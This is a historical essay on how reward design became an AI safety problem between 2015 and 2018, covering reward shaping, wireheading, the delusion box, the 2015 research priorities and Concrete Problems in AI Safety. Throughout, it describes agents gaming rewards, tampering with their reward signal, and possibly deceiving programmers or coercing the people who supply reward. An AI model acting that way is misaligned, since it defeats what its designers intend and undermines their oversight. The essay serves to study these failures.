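# How reward design became an AI safety problem, 2015 to 2018

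## Reward functions before 2015

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A human designer writes the rule that determines the reward, as a proxy for what the designer wants done, such as winning a game or driving across town without hitting anything. When the rule doesn't match what the designer wants, training pushes the program towards what the rule rewards. Until about 2015, most researchers treated this as a practical nuisance they could fix by adjusting the reward values until the program behaved as intended. By the end of 2018, it was central to several research programmes on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that do what people intend.

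### The setting

The standard model has an *agent*, which makes the decisions, and an *environment*, which is everything the agent deals with. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent chooses an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. The *reward function* is the rule that determines the reward. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning is a search for a better policy.

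"Better" means a higher expected *return*, the sum of the rewards over time:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A value below 1 makes later rewards count for less, and at 1 the return is the plain sum of the rewards.

For example, if a robot moves on a grid, the state is the square it occupies, the actions are moves in the four compass directions, and the reward can be −1 for every move until it reaches a goal square. If the goal is four moves away, the direct route has a return of −4 without discounting, and a six-move detour has a return of −6. With γ = 0.9, the returns are about −3.44 and −4.69, so the direct route is still better. The reward function favors this route without specifying which way the robot should go. Knox recommends reward functions of this kind in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* because the return has a plain meaning.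 In this example, the undiscounted return is the negative of the number of moves taken to reach the goal.

The model assumes what reinforcement learning researchers call the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, takes the hypothesis from Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the field's dogmas. Before 2015, researchers mostly treated it as a working premise, which left the designer to find the right signal.

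Inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell introduced in 1998, infers a reward function from observed behaviour. This is inherently difficult because several reward functions often fit the same behaviour equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues showed this in detail in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022).

### Sparse rewards and shaping

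The reward that best matches the designer's goal is often the hardest to learn from. In Sorg's chess example, a designer who wants the agent to win can reward it for winning and punish it for losing, but then the agent plays a whole game before it receives any signal, and the signal does not show which moves helped. Researchers call such rewards *sparse*. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) compares the agent to a student whose only graded assignment is the final exam.

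The usual remedy is *reward shaping*, adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. The chess designer might add a small reward for capturing the opponent's queen. The idea came from animal training. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 proposed building up complex behaviour by guiding animals through simple steps. But an agent that maximises total reward can't distinguish the intermediate rewards from the reward for the actual goal. In lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a soccer robot earns a reward for scoring and an intermediate reward for getting the ball. The intermediate reward adds up faster than the reward for scoring, so the robot vibrates against the ball and never shoots.

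In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm used shaping to help an agent learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal at the same time. In their first experiments, riding towards the goal earned the agent a reward, but riding away from it carried no penalty. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward whenever it headed towards the goal and losing none when it headed away. Randløv and Alstrøm themselves remarked that their reward function had rewarded this behaviour.

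*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) simplifies the bicycle example to a line of four positions with the goal at the far end. Each move earns −1, except the move into the goal, which earns 100, and there is no discounting. A shaping reward then adds 3 for every forward move that doesn't reach the goal, and nothing for a move back. A step forward now earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back earns −1, so going forward and back earns 1 and leaves the bicycle where it was. The bicycle can repeat this loop forever, and each repetition raises the return, so finishing is never better than looping once more.

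### The potential-based theorem

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way out in 1999. Their recipe is to give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can be any rough measure of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it moves to a less promising one. The theorem is that adding this shaping term F to the original reward does not change which policies are optimal.

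In the bicycle example, suppose the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now earns −1 − 3 = −4. The table compares the three reward functions, with the last two rows starting from the first position.

| | Original reward | Paying for progress only | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step forward | −1 | +2 | +2 |
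| One step back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Forward and back | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One loop, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |

With potential-based shaping, the shaping terms around any loop sum to zero, so shaping does not change the loop's total reward. Along a whole route, the terms cancel in pairs, leaving only the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. This difference is 9 for every route here, so adding it cannot change which route is best.

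The general proof takes a few lines, and Klassen goes through it. Write Q(s, a) for the best expected return available after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which equates it with the expected value of the next reward plus the discounted best return from the next state:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

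Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

The term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is F. So the quantity Q − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation for the shaped reward R + F, which makes it the Q of the shaped problem. Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, subtracting it changes no ranking of actions, and the best action in each state stays the best. The same argument covers policies that fall a little short of the optimum. (With γ = 1 the goal state needs separate treatment.)

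The proof is also a guide to choosing a potential. If Φ(s) equals the optimal value of every state, the value left to learn is zero everywhere and the task becomes easy. Designers don't know the optimal values in advance, but an estimate can help. Ng, Harada and Russell tested this on a grid where a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. They roughly estimated the number of moves left as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

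Evan Porteus had already established a similar result in 1975, according to the *Reward Shaping* notes. The 1999 version gave reinforcement learning a test for distinguishing harmless hints from harmful ones.

The theorem guarantees only that potential-based shaping will not make the original reward function a worse statement of the task. If the original omits something the designer cares about, the shaped version will omit it too. Designers have also used the theorem less than one might expect. Knox and four co-authors examined published reward functions for self-driving cars. They found eight papers that used shaping and whose reward functions they could reconstruct in full, and none of the eight used a recognised safe method.

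Most designers have worked by trial and error. They write a reward function, train an agent on it, look at what the agent does, change the function and train again. When Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way. Designers who work this way catch only the problems they notice with the algorithm they are using. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) warn that the method overfits reward functions to the learning algorithm used, so they can work badly with another. The resulting functions can also fail basic checks. Of nine driving reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave a higher return to a car that crashes halfway through its trip than to one that stays parked. This happens when the reward for progress outweighs the penalty for crashing. For example, if a function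 gives 1 point for each stretch of road and subtracts 1 for a crash, a car that drives four stretches and then crashes scores 3, while a parked car scores 0.

Bicycle agents have improved considerably since 1998. Those in *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024) keep a simulated bicycle upright at 2 to 7 metres per second and steer it along set paths that include slaloms and lane changes. Researchers are still studying how to choose informative rewards. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), a doctoral thesis from Saarland University, includes a method by which agents design their own rewards as they learn.

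### The optimal reward problem

The 1999 theorem treats the designer's reward function as fixed and asks what one may safely add to it. Around 2010 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg took a different line and separated two reward functions that standard practice had merged. One expresses the designer's goals and serves to evaluate the agent. The other guides the agent's learning. The *optimal reward problem* is to choose the second so that the agent does as well as possible by the first:

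R* = argmax over R of E[designer's return, given an agent that learns from R].

The two can differ because real agents are limited. An agent with unlimited ability to maximise expected reward would need only the designer's own function. A chess program that looks only a few moves ahead, however, will usually find no win or loss within that range, and a reward for taking the queen gives it a goal it can find. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* extends the point to limits in how an agent represents its surroundings and in its learning algorithm. Sorg's thesis shows that an agent with poor modelling assumptions performs better if the designer penalises it for visiting the situations it models badly. It also shows that an agent that tracks its own uncertainty but lacks the computing power to plan around it explores efficiently if it receives extra reward where the uncertainty is high.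 Neither the penalty nor the bonus is part of the designer's goals. Potential-based shaping generally ignores the properties of the agent, and Sorg found that for some agents even the best shaping reward falls short of the best reward overall. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, presents an algorithm that adjusts the reward function step by step while the agent runs.

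This makes "write down what you want" poor advice for a limited agent. The advice also depends on a large assumption, which Sorg acknowledges, that designers know what they want. His introduction describes a designer who punishes a self-driving car for crashing, rewards it for arriving, and must decide whether to also punish speeding or changing lanes too often. The finished car drives on the shoulder of the road because the designer did not penalize doing so. Sorg classifies this problem as "preference elicitation", mentions inverse reinforcement learning as related work, and sets the problem aside, but much of the later safety research starts from it.

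### Goodhart's law and wireheading

A second body of thought about rewards grew up at some distance from this engineering work, and most of it was theoretical. Its oldest ingredient comes from economics. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version of *Goodhart's law* is that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. A *proxy reward*, a measurable reward used in place of what the designer wants, is a target of exactly this sort. On most bicycle rides, time spent heading for the goal goes together with getting there. An agent that searches hard for the highest score will find the rides on which the two separate, if there are any. (Researchers later divided such failures into four kinds.)

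*Wireheading* is a more drastic possibility, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task. The word alludes to brain stimulation experiments like the one James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954, in which rats worked for electrical stimulation of certain regions of the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made a similar argument about AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect reinforcement learner that no computer could run. According to LessWrong's summary, he argued that AIXI would find ways to control the channel that delivers its reward, and that its users could then no longer train it to do what they wanted.

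In 2011 Ring and Orseau made this more precise in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagined a device, the *delusion box*, between the agent and the world. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, and the agent can reprogram the box at will. They asked which of four idealised agents, all modelled on AIXI, would use the box.

The reinforcement learner receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau worked out when it will do so. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box being real, and r the average reward it expects without using the box if the box is real. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), even if the agent could earn the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore worth more once P > 1/(2 −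 r). If r is 0.5, the agent will switch to the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box is real.

An agent whose goal is to bring about certain observations also uses the box, because faking them can be quicker than achieving them. So does an agent rewarded for correct predictions, since it can feed itself a sequence that is trivial to predict. Only the fourth agent, which seeks knowledge of its environment, has reason to avoid constant use of the box, because the box cuts it off from what it has yet to learn. Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems, and their agents are uncomputable and have already explored enough to treat the box as a real option. But they opened their discussion of the box with a more practical example, in which a designer rewards a robot for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, hoping it will explore, and the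 robot discovers that it can earn the reward by turning in circles.

Bill Hibbard replied that the fault lay in defining utility over observations. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he argued for an agent that builds a model of the world and computes its utility from that model, so that faking an observation would not increase its utility. Hibbard accepted that this requires an accurate model, but answered that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. His example was that someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer is in danger whatever they value. Under his proposal, someone still has to specify which features of the modelled world count toward utility.

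The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought these concerns to a wide readership in *Superintelligence* (2014). He warned that a machine far more capable than people might achieve its goal as literally specified in ways its programmers never intended, or seize control of its own reward.

Daniel Dewey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, named the problem in "Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle", which appeared at a Stanford symposium in March 2014, among the papers in AAAI's *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement* (2014). *Reward engineering* means designing rewards so that an agent that maximises them behaves as intended. Dewey's principle is that this becomes more important and more difficult as reinforcement learning systems become more general and more autonomous. The bicycle agent could do little except steer and lean, and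 its designers could watch it circle and then rewrite the reward. A more general agent has more ways of earning reward that its designer has not thought of, possibly including interference with the reward signal, and a more autonomous one may act on a mistaken reward for a long time before anyone checks its behaviour.

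## The 2015 open letter and its research priorities

Dewey presented his principle at a symposium in March 2014. Ten months later, he co-wrote with two others a research agenda for the whole field, which included a one-sentence version of the principle. The agenda came out of "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", a conference held in Puerto Rico in January 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before. According to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people attended over three days, and the main results were an open letter, the research agenda and a $10 million donation from Elon Musk.

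The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, is only a few paragraphs long. Its signatories observed that AI researchers had mostly developed techniques "neutral with respect to purpose", and they recommended more work on making AI systems robust and beneficial, writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." The letter does not mention rewards or superintelligence, and the closest it comes to a warning is the phrase "potential pitfalls".

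The letter's mildness probably helped it attract signatures. Over 8,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and the three founders of DeepMind. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also signed, as did Hibbard and Orseau, who had disagreed about the delusion box, and two graduate students, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who would soon write about reward design. The letter was so general that signing it is weak evidence of what someone thought about any particular risk.

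The agenda attached to the letter shares its title, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015). Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and the physicist Max Tegmark, the institute's president, drafted it with input from people at the conference. The draft was last updated on 23 January 2015. They published the finished article in *AI Magazine*, in an issue dated 31 December 2015, and posted it to the preprint server arXiv in February 2016.

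### Verification, validity, security and control

The article is ten pages long. It begins with economics, law and ethics, including unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, and autonomous weapons. The computer science section that follows divides the ways an AI system can fail into four areas. The long-term half of the article, on systems that might surpass people at most mental tasks, is organised around the same four areas.

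| Area | Question or aim | A short-term topic | A long-term topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" | Proving that a self-driving car's software meets formal constraints | Systems that modify themselves repeatedly |
| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" | Requirements that permit unwanted behaviour | Giving powerful systems the right values |
| Security | Preventing manipulation by outsiders | Cyberattacks on AI systems | "Containers" for systems that may misbehave |
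| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" | Handing control from a car to its driver | Systems that do not resist being switched off |

Reward design belongs under validity because of how validity differs from verification. When engineers verify an agent, they prove that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Russell and colleagues point out that a verified agent can still go wrong in two ways. The assumptions φ may be false in the real world, so that the agent violates ψ, or the agent may satisfy ψ and still behave in ways that people find highly undesirable.

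A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates both. Suppose its makers have proved that it will collect as much dirt as possible (ψ), provided that the floor is level and everything loose on it is dirt (φ). In a house with a staircase, φ is false, and the robot violates ψ by falling down the stairs and collecting nothing. An earring on the carpet also makes φ false. The robot still satisfies ψ, but in doing so it sucks up the earring, a harm that would not have occurred if everything loose on the floor had been dirt.

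The requirement ψ can also be wrong even when φ is true. Russell and colleagues take their example from the textbook Russell wrote with Peter Norvig. A robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its dirt container. It will dump the dirt on the floor, collect it, and dump it again.

Suppose the robot earns one point per gram collected and the room holds 10 grams. Cleaning the room once earns 10 points. Dumping and re-collecting the dirt five times brings the total to 60, and there is no upper limit if the robot keeps going. The textbook's remedy is to base the score on how clean the floor is. One way to do that is to subtract a point for every gram dumped. The total for any run is then the grams of dirt on the floor at the start minus the grams at the end, so it can never exceed 10, and dumping and re-collecting dirt adds nothing.

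This is the same kind of loop as the bicycle's, and the fix has the same form as potential-based shaping, with the potential equal to minus the grams of dirt on the floor. But the 1999 theorem takes the original reward as given. Here that reward is the amount of dirt collected, so a person has to notice that it isn't what they wanted.

Russell and colleagues point out that nobody can verify a specification. An engineer can prove that a program meets its specification, but proving that this leads to desirable behaviour would require a separate formal definition of "desirable", which doesn't exist. If it did, it would be natural to use it as the specification, and the same doubt would then apply to it. Ordinary software has this problem too, and programmers often find a correct specification harder to write than correct code. A reward function is a specification in this sense. Proving that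 an agent has found the optimal policy for its reward function shows that the agent was built correctly, but doesn't show that the reward function leads to desirable behaviour.

### The long-term validity passage

Russell and colleagues discuss reward explicitly only in the article's last paragraph on long-term validity, after calling for research on how learned concepts carry over to radically new situations and on the foundations of decision-making. Their argument there has three steps, each stated with its own degree of confidence.

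Russell and colleagues consider agents that act "autonomously and powerfully across many domains". They argue that writing down human preferences for such an agent "may not be practical", and give the example of a utility function that covers an entire body of law. Even a literal translation of the law is far beyond anyone's ability, they write, and would work badly anyway, because legislators assume that people with ordinary human values will interpret the law case by case.

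*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* then claims that once reinforcement learning systems are very capable and general, "an effect similar to Goodhart's Law is likely to occur", in which agents "attempt to manipulate or directly control their reward signals". This is the most confident claim in its paragraph and has the least support. The paper cites only Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for it, and gives no argument about how capable an agent would have to be or what kind of training would produce the behaviour.

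The sentence also treats two problems with different remedies as one. The vacuum cleaner illustrates Goodhart's law, since the robot gives its dirt counter more dirt to count without altering the counter. An agent that controls its reward signal interferes with the counter itself. Researchers later called the first behavior reward gaming and the second reward tampering. Better requirements would fix the robot's behavior, but they wouldn't obviously help against an agent that can overwrite whatever score the requirements produce. Russell and colleagues never connect the two passages. The vacuum cleaner appears in the short-term half as a problem of software specification, and that passage doesn't use the word "reward".

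The third step is a suggestion that systems might learn values while they run, for which inverse reinforcement learning "may offer a viable approach". The description of this method changed slightly during 2015. In the January draft, the system infers the preferences of another actor that it assumes is a reinforcement learner. In the published version, the actor is "rational or nearly rational". The new wording is more general but has the same problem, because people often act against their own preferences, and a system that assumes otherwise will infer the wrong ones.

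The article contains nothing more on the subject. The word "reward" occurs twice in the body of the text, and one of those uses refers to lucrative markets. The article reports no experiments, which is normal for a list of research priorities, so it gave readers who doubted the prediction about reward signals no reason to change their minds. "Reward hacking" came into use as the name of a research problem only with a paper published the following year.

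### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agenda

On the difficulty of writing down preferences, Russell and colleagues cite two reports from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. One is its research agenda of 23 December 2014, Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. Four of its six topics concern the theory of reliable reasoning, such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent. Learning what to value is a single topic here too. Soares and Fallenstein expect trouble with rewards because agents that are extremely good at maximising a reward computed from their observations will probably seize control of the observations. They argue that punishing agents for trying would only give them a reason to deceive their programmers until they could no longer be stopped. They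 also held that in safety-critical work the theory must come before the application, a ranking that the open letter did not adopt.

The fuller treatment is Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), which MIRI released on 29 January 2015, six days after the last update to the Puerto Rico draft. Soares argues that goals simple enough to write down leave out much of what people value. He quotes Russell's remark that a system optimising some variables will often push the ones left out of its objective to extreme values. His main example is an old proposal of Hibbard's, to train a program to recognise happy faces and voices and then build a machine that produces as many of them as possible. The cheapest way to do this is to manufacture huge numbers of tiny animatronic dolls, because the objective contains nothing about the size or moral worth of whatever is smiling. (Hibbard later acknowledged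 the flaw.)

If the dolls are forbidden, the machine might drug people, and if drugs are forbidden too, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. Each ban rules out one method, but the machine still maximises the same count. This is an argument against designers' usual practice of watching the agent and correcting its reward, at least for agents whose failure would be unacceptable.

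Soares's alternative is to train a system on labelled examples of good and bad outcomes, as programmers do with cat classifiers because they can't define a cat by hand. He acknowledges that this may reproduce the problem. If the examples contain happy people and suffering people but no dolls, the system may well learn that anything shaped like a person and proclaiming happiness is valuable. He wants the system to notice such gaps and ask about them, but he leaves open how it would choose its questions. It might spend weeks asking about wind patterns before it asked whether brains matter. He discusses using an ordinary reward signal instead in a single footnote, where he expects it to work only until the system gains decisive control of the signal.

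The reasoning in the two MIRI reports is more careful than in the open letter's agenda, but nearly all of it rests on thought experiments about superintelligent machines. The exception, cited in both reports, is a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to build an oscillator instead built a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. MIRI later announced a second agenda, on machine learning, and planned to spend about half of its research time on it. One of that agenda's two main problems was how to specify objective functions.

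### The 2015 grants

The Puerto Rico agenda also became the basis for a grant programme. On 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute announced that it would fund 37 teams out of nearly 300 applicants (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Musk's donation covered most of the cost, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, added $1,186,000. Sources differ on the total. The announcement gave about $7 million and the institute's annual report $7.1 million, although the awards listed in that report add up to $6,704,830. The institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million.

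The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a policy research centre. The projects below came closest to the problem of giving a system the right objective or overseeing it. The amounts come from the annual report, and the aims come from the project summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*.

| Recipient | Award | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, UC Berkeley | $342,727 | Learn what people want by observing them |
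| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | $250,000 | Model agents that do not resist correction |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | $227,212 | Infer preferences from imperfect human choices |
| Daniel Weld, University of Washington | $200,000 | Give agents social norms that rule out harmful side effects |
| Paul Christiano, UC Berkeley | $50,000 | Let a prediction of the operator's judgement guide the system |
| Kaj Sotala, Theiss Research | $20,000 | Teach systems moral concepts in the way people learn them |

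Together these grants total $1,089,939, about 16% of the listed funding. A broader count could also include the grants Vincent Conitzer and Francesca Rossi received for work on moral principles in AI systems.

Russell and Evans both addressed the weak point of inverse reinforcement learning, which is its assumption that people act in their own best interests. Russell noted in his summary that our failure to cure cancer so far isn't evidence that we don't care about it. Evans planned to model procrastination and impulsive behaviour, and to check the inferred preferences against people's own accounts of what they want. Christiano instead proposed a system that would do what a human operator would have decided if consulted, without having to consult the operator every time. He noted that the system might predict the operator wrongly, and that the operator might be unable to judge matters too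 complex to reason about unaided. The second obstacle became a research problem of its own, called scalable oversight.

Several recipients went on to write the papers that made reward design a research field. Russell co-wrote the Berkeley papers of 2016 and 2017 on robots that are uncertain about their reward. Christiano and Steinhardt co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, and Christiano was the lead author of the 2017 paper on learning rewards from human comparisons. It is hard to say how much the grants contributed to this work. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that his group's work had been "funded previously by FLI", but Christiano's award was small, and Steinhardt's grant of $88,050 paid for a summer programme for gifted high-school students rather than research.

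Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) counts 43 peer-reviewed papers from the programme. It also records a growing worry that some applicants had relabelled work they would have done anyway. Dewey, one of the two people whose judgements it reports, had helped to run the programme and was by then Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI, so the update wasn't an outside review.

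An earlier account, Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), noted that deep learning was under-represented among the funded projects, a gap that mattered more for reward design. The small budgets may have contributed by leading some strong applicants to withdraw. Open Philanthropy's technical adviser Dario Amodei, who was among those who read the applications for it, was the lead author of "Concrete Problems" a year later.

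## Concrete Problems in AI Safety, 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, made "reward hacking" the name of a research problem. The paper has six authors. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and John Schulman at OpenAI, a new non-profit laboratory. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Paul Christiano at UC Berkeley. The acknowledgements credit Christiano's small grant from the Future of Life Institute.

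### Why accidents

Amodei and colleagues limit their subject to accidents, by which they mean harmful behaviour that the designer of a machine learning system did not intend. Accidents happen when designers choose the wrong objective function, are careless about the learning process, or make other mistakes in building the system. (An *objective function* is whatever quantity a learning system maximises. In reinforcement learning it is the total reward.)

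Most public discussion of such accidents had been about superintelligent machines with the wrong goal. Amodei and colleagues thought these scenarios were unnecessary for discussing the problem and led to imprecise speculation. Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), described the paper's five problems as "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

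Two months later, Conn (2016) published an interview in *Transcript* in which Amodei explained the choice. He had worked on speech recognition and had seen systems that nearly matched people on clean recordings fail badly on accents and noise. He found research on such failures scattered across largely unrelated fields, and much of it predated the recent advances in deep learning. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he wanted problems he could test on existing systems. He called this disagreement with people who worried about long-term risk "more tactical". He thought Bostrom's scenarios described the same problems in a system more powerful than people.

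Like the 2015 research priorities, *Concrete Problems* reports no experiments, but it suggests experiments for each problem, starting with ones simple enough to run in a toy environment.

Amodei and colleagues expected accidents to matter more as reinforcement learning spread, as agents and their surroundings became more complex, and as systems acted with less supervision. This expectation is close to Dewey's principle about reward engineering. They added that an agent may have to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward dangerously, which may be why researchers had studied the problem so little.

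### Three sources, five problems

The paper sorts accidents by where the design process went wrong, and illustrates each problem with a fictional robot that cleans an office.

| Source of the accident | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker than going around it |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Disable its vision so that it finds no messes |
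| Objective too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone because it cannot ask about every object |
| Faulty learning | Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Faulty learning | Robustness to distributional shift | Use chemicals meant for a factory floor in an office |

If the objective is wrong, the agent causes harm even when it learns perfectly from unlimited data. If the objective is right but hard to evaluate often, the agent has to extrapolate from a few evaluations and may do so badly. In the last two rows, the designer has the right objective, but the agent can cause harm because of what it has not yet learned.

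Safe exploration and distributional shift already had a large literature, and better reward design would not solve either. Safe exploration is difficult because an agent learns by trying things, and some mistakes are irreversible. The makers of a robot helicopter can program it to climb whenever it comes too near the ground, but this works only if they know every danger in advance. Otherwise they can let it practise in a simulator, or high enough to recover from any error. Distributional shift arises when designers train a system on one kind of data and use it on another. Amodei and colleagues want such a system to do well on the new data most of the time and to detect when it is doing badly. Speech recognisers at the time often failed at both, transcribing noisy speech wrongly and with high confidence.

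### Six causes of reward hacking

If the program that computes an agent's reward has a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets data overwrite adjacent memory, the agent could exploit it to give itself an enormous score. Nothing in its training would distinguish this from a legitimate way to earn reward, because to the agent the flaw is part of how the environment works. Amodei and colleagues call this *reward hacking*, and use the same term for much more ordinary cases, such as a robot that makes messes in order to clean them up, as the textbook vacuum cleaner did. They trace the problem to six causes.

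The first is *partially observed goals*. The designer wants a clean office, but the reward can depend only on what the robot's sensors detect. Suppose the robot loses one point every minute for each mess in view, and there are ten messes, which it can clear at a rate of one a minute. It would lose 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 points by cleaning the office and none by closing its eyes at the start. In theory, some reward function over the robot's actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but it would have to take the whole history into account, so that a robot that saw ten messes and then closed its eyes would keep losing points for them. Amodei and colleagues say that such a function is often far too complicated to use.

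*Complicated systems* are more likely to contain a usable hack, just as longer programs contain more bugs. The likelihood grows as the agent and its available strategies become more complex. The paper's example is the video game Super Mario, in which a player can in principle make the game execute arbitrary code. An agent that did this could get a high score without playing well.

Some goals require *abstract rewards*. "Tidy" is hard to define in terms of pixels, so a designer might train a neural network to recognise tidiness and use its output as the reward. But small, deliberate changes to an image can make such networks misclassify it. A learned reward function takes in many variables, and if it gives wrongly high values along any of them, an agent seeking high reward may find them. For example, a robot might learn to arrange rubbish in a pattern that the network scores as tidy.

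*Goodhart's law* covers proxies that stop working once an agent optimises them. For example, a designer might notice that a cleaning robot cleans more on days when it uses more bleach, and so reward it for using bleach. That correlation held while the robot was trying to clean. If one litre is normally used to clean ten rooms, a robot that pours ten litres down the drain gets the reward meant for cleaning a hundred.

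In a *feedback loop*, part of the objective reinforces itself. For example, an advertising system might use clicks to judge which ads are most useful and show popular ads in larger type. If two ads are equally useful but one happens to get 55 of the first 100 clicks, the system enlarges that ad, more people notice and click on it, and the system enlarges it again. The ad's brief lead turns into permanent dominance, and clicks now mostly reflect the size of the type. Amodei and colleagues consider this a special case of Goodhart's law.

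The last cause is *environmental embedding*. The standard model of reinforcement learning treats reward as coming from the environment, but something physical has to compute it, even when it is only the score in a board game. An agent with enough freedom of action could tamper with the sensor that counts the score, which is called wireheading. Amodei and colleagues thought this was an especially hard kind of reward hacking to prevent. They were particularly concerned about systems in which a person supplies the reward, since the agent would then have an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

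Amodei and colleagues call both reward gaming (the bleach example) and reward tampering (the sensor example) reward hacking, but their list separates the two, which the 2015 priorities had treated as one problem. The causes overlap more than they acknowledge. The number of visible messes is a good measure of cleanliness until a robot optimises it, so the example of the robot closing its eyes illustrates Goodhart's law just as well as the bleach example.

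Amodei and colleagues did not present these problems as an emergency, since engineers could catch a broken feedback loop in an advertising system during testing, or replace the system at the cost of some revenue. But they noted that agents were already winning video games by exploiting glitches, that a hack inside a larger system can go unnoticed, and that an agent with an easy source of reward has no reason to give it up. They also argued that because the causes are so general, a bad objective is not just an individual designer's mistake.

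### Ten remedies

The paper offers ten remedies, all of them preliminary. Four make the reward itself harder to exploit.

*Reward capping* sets a maximum reward, which removes the incentive to try unlikely strategies with enormous payoffs, such as the buffer overflow. The designer may have to cap the total reward as well as the reward at each step. Capping does not stop the robot from closing its eyes, because doing so earns no more than a perfectly clean office would. Using *multiple rewards* means combining several measures, for instance by taking the lowest. If two cameras count messes and the reward depends on the higher count, the robot gains nothing by covering one lens. Turning off the lights would still fool both cameras, and Amodei and colleagues accept that some bad behaviour will affect every measure in the same way. *Counterexample resistance* applies existing methods for making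 neural networks harder to fool, such as training them on inputs designed to fool them. It addresses only hacks that exploit a learned component.

*Adversarial reward functions* are the most ambitious of the four. Ordinarily, the reward function stays fixed while a capable agent searches it for weaknesses. Amodei and colleagues suggest making the reward function an agent too, which would explore the environment for situations that the first agent rates highly but a person would rate low. This second agent would have to be more powerful than the first, "in a somewhat subtle sense" that they do not spell out. Sodhani (2018), in *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gives a reason for hope, which is that checking a room for rubbish is easier than cleaning it.

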